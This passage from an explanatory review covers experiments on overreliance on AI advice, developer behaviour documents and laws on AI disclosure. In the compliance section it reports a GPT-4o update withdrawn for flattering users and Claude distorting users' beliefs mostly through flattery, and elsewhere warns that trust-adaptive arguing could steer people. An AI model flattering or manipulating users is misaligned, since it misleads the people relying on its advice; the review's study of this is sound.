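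There was also little overreliance to remove. People who saw the advice with the photographs made the same error as the program in 21 of the 75 cases where it was wrong, and people who answered before seeing the advice made that error on their own in about 19.

In another experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the program's answer. They did so for about 27% of the pairs, and were more likely to follow advice they had requested than advice that appeared automatically. This helped when the program was right, but they went without its help on the other pairs. In the remaining experiment, 77 people always saw the program's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked for it on about 13% of the pairs, apparently when they doubted the answer, and then agreed with the program less, even when it was right. Overall accuracy did not improve in either experiment.

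### Giving people part of a reason, or a reason against

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether partial explanations make people think more about a suggested solution than full ones do. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and the fewest with full explanations.

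This fits what Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes. An explanation such as the steps of a path or a spelling correction can let people check an answer quickly, and leaving part of it out removes some of what they need to do so. Partial explanations may be more useful where full ones only persuade, as they did with the medical students, but these two tasks can't show that.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried changing the AI's explanation to suit the user's state of mind. People with degrees each answered 30 school science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For every problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

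Doctors made worse decisions when their trust in the AI was very high or very low. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was 4 or below, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

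Giving people reasons in favour of the AI's advice when their trust was low reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task. Giving them reasons against the advice when their trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. The widely quoted "up to 38%" is therefore the best low-trust result, and much of that gain came from people accepting more good advice.

In these experiments, inappropriate reliance is the share of wrong advice people accepted plus the share of right advice they rejected, counting only cases in which they had first disagreed with the AI. On the two-option science questions, this is the reverse of the reliance measures that Schemmer and colleagues use. Switching at random would give a total of 100%, and perfect reliance would give 0%. When Srinivasan and Thomason used a real language model, the total at moments of high or low trust was 83.5% without the added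 reasons and 68.2% with them. People therefore went from about 17 percentage points better than random switching to about 32. Few other interventions have improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong this much.

The result needs confirming, because each version had only 30 participants, or 20 when the participants were doctors. The groups also became less comparable as the task went on, because the added reasons could change people's trust, and so which people and problems later counted as cases of high or low trust.

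Always giving the same kind of reasons worked less well. Always giving reasons in favour of the AI's advice made the doctors less accurate. Reasons against it, when given every time, made people do worse at moments of high trust if the AI's confidence scores were too high, perhaps because people stop reading a warning that never changes.

Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer to a science question before giving their own also helped when their trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds before the answer to say that the AI was thinking did not help. Pausing only when trust is high takes less time than Buçinca's design, which paused before every decision. But high trust is sometimes justified, and the pause then mostly wastes people's time.

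Outside the laboratory, a system would have to find out how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and similar clues, and could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Few users would put up with being asked how much they trust the system after every answer. People also seldom learn straight away whether an answer was right, whereas these participants did.

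A system that argues harder when its user is doubtful could also help someone who wanted to steer people. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against this use and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust. The half of the method that gives reasons against an answer is safer, since a company with something to sell has little use for it.

### What people say about trust and what they do

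In Spillner's experiment, participants' stated trust in the AI only weakly predicted how often they agreed with it. The correlation was 0.25, so differences in stated trust accounted for only about 6% of the differences in agreement. People who felt they knew little about university studies said they trusted the AI less, but agreed with it just as often.

Srinivasan and Thomason report stronger correlations, of 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but these measure something different from Spillner and colleagues' figure. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by the trust rating that came before them and compared the groups' averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, which makes a correlation look much stronger. They also asked about trust just before each decision, whereas Spillner and colleagues asked once at the end. So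 people tend to follow a machine more when their trust in it is high, but a questionnaire does little to predict whether a particular person will follow it.

Designers who choose between two versions of a system by asking people which they trust could easily choose the wrong one. In Spillner's experiment, trust ratings were higher with explanations than without among people who answered before seeing the prediction (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), but lower among people who saw the prediction immediately (3.09 against 3.25). Explanations had no significant effect on how often either group followed wrong predictions.

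### What developers say their models should do

Most chatbot users will never see a forced pause or a counter-argument designed by a psychologist, so much depends on how the chatbot behaves by default. Two of the largest developers have published long documents about this behavior, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

OpenAI and Anthropic both address flattery. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's February 2025 revision aimed for a model that acts like "a firm sounding board" and does not hand out praise. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that it is fine for Claude to say things that are hard to hear, and that doing so can be a way of caring about someone. A chatbot that followed these rules would contradict its users when they were wrong, so it would remain useful as a second opinion.

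According to both documents, the model should also express uncertainty, but this helps only as far as the model can identify its doubtful answers.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, accepts users' reliance on Claude when they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code may not want a programming lesson, for example, but someone who has said they want to learn should get help learning. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. These rules are hard for a chatbot to follow because it has to judge from a conversation what its user would want on reflection. The users in Sharma's study who sent messages drafted by Claude had asked for them, and some regretted it only afterwards.

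Anthropic worries about dependence but is open to Claude being human-like in some ways. Its constitution, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, says that encouraging Claude to embrace certain human-like qualities "may be actively desirable" because Claude learned from human writing and will probably reason with human concepts anyway. The constitution also tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object to presenting the system as something close to a person, and they want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

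Their objection is stronger for people who confide in a chatbot or treat it as a friend than for people who ask it factual questions.

### Do the models comply?

OpenAI says that the Model Spec gives people something concrete to examine and question. Outsiders can compare it with what the model does, which they cannot do with an unpublished policy. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and reserves fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. It accepts that fixed rules are easier to test but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Relying on judgement makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Claude has broken the constitution.

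Evidence on compliance is patchy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents OpenAI's revision of the document and early results on how well its models followed it, but OpenAI has an interest in those results because it graded its own models. Less than three months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users, contrary to the Model Spec. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

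Claude's record is mixed too. When it distorted users' beliefs in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, it did so mostly through flattery, and users who formed a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains a model on such ratings works against its own rule on flattery.

Both examples are old by the standards of the field, and Sharma's conversations took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution. They show that a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, but they don't show how well current models follow these documents. Outsiders could test for flattery without access to a model's workings by asking it the same question many times, sometimes adding that the user believes a particular answer, and counting how often its answer changes to match.

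### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias", and disregard or override that output.

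This duty requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, and they could meet it without showing that anyone relies on the system less. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's participants missed just as many problems after learning about the bias. Being able to override an answer also helps only people who can tell it is wrong.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have separate safety rules, such as medical devices.

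Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this requirement begins to apply.

China and California have gone further for chatbots that act as companions. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in when a user showed signs of dependence. As the start date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

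California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it isn't one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law does not cover bots that a business uses only for customer service.

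### Does disclosure change reliance?

Telling people that they are talking to a machine probably does little to stop them following its wrong answers, since participants in most experiments on overreliance already knew. Bad advice still misled doctors in Gaube's experiment when it was labeled as coming from an AI, and Logg's participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

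Kokje and colleagues describe similar findings on matching faces. In a study by Howard and colleagues (2020), people said they trusted an AI's judgement more than another person's, but they performed about equally well with either. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that people took an AI's judgements into account even after the researchers told them not to.

Disclosure seems to matter more for relationships than for reliance on factual advice. Kleinert's participants felt closer to a language model than to a person only when they thought the model was human. People who know what they are talking to can decide whether to confide in it, which is a good reason for these laws even if people rely on the advice just as much. But the experiments identified the adviser at the start or alongside each piece of advice, and measured the effect within minutes or hours. They didn't test how a reminder affects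 someone who has talked to the same companion every day for months.

People do respond to information about an adviser beyond the fact that it is an AI. In an earlier study, Kokje and colleagues (2024) told people different accuracy rates for a face-matching program whose real accuracy never changed. People followed the program more when they thought it was more accurate. A law requiring developers to state a system's accuracy would therefore probably change how much people relied on it, but the figure would mislead them if it came from easier cases than theirs.

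Developers could also disclose the values that may shape a system's answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reported that people relied on an AI less when writing if they were told about values it may hold. Disclosure interrupts people less than a forced pause. It is harder to judge whether relying less is an improvement in writing than in diagnosis, because writing often has no right answer to compare with. It would be an improvement for people like those in Jakesch's experiment, who adopted an assistant's opinions without noticing.
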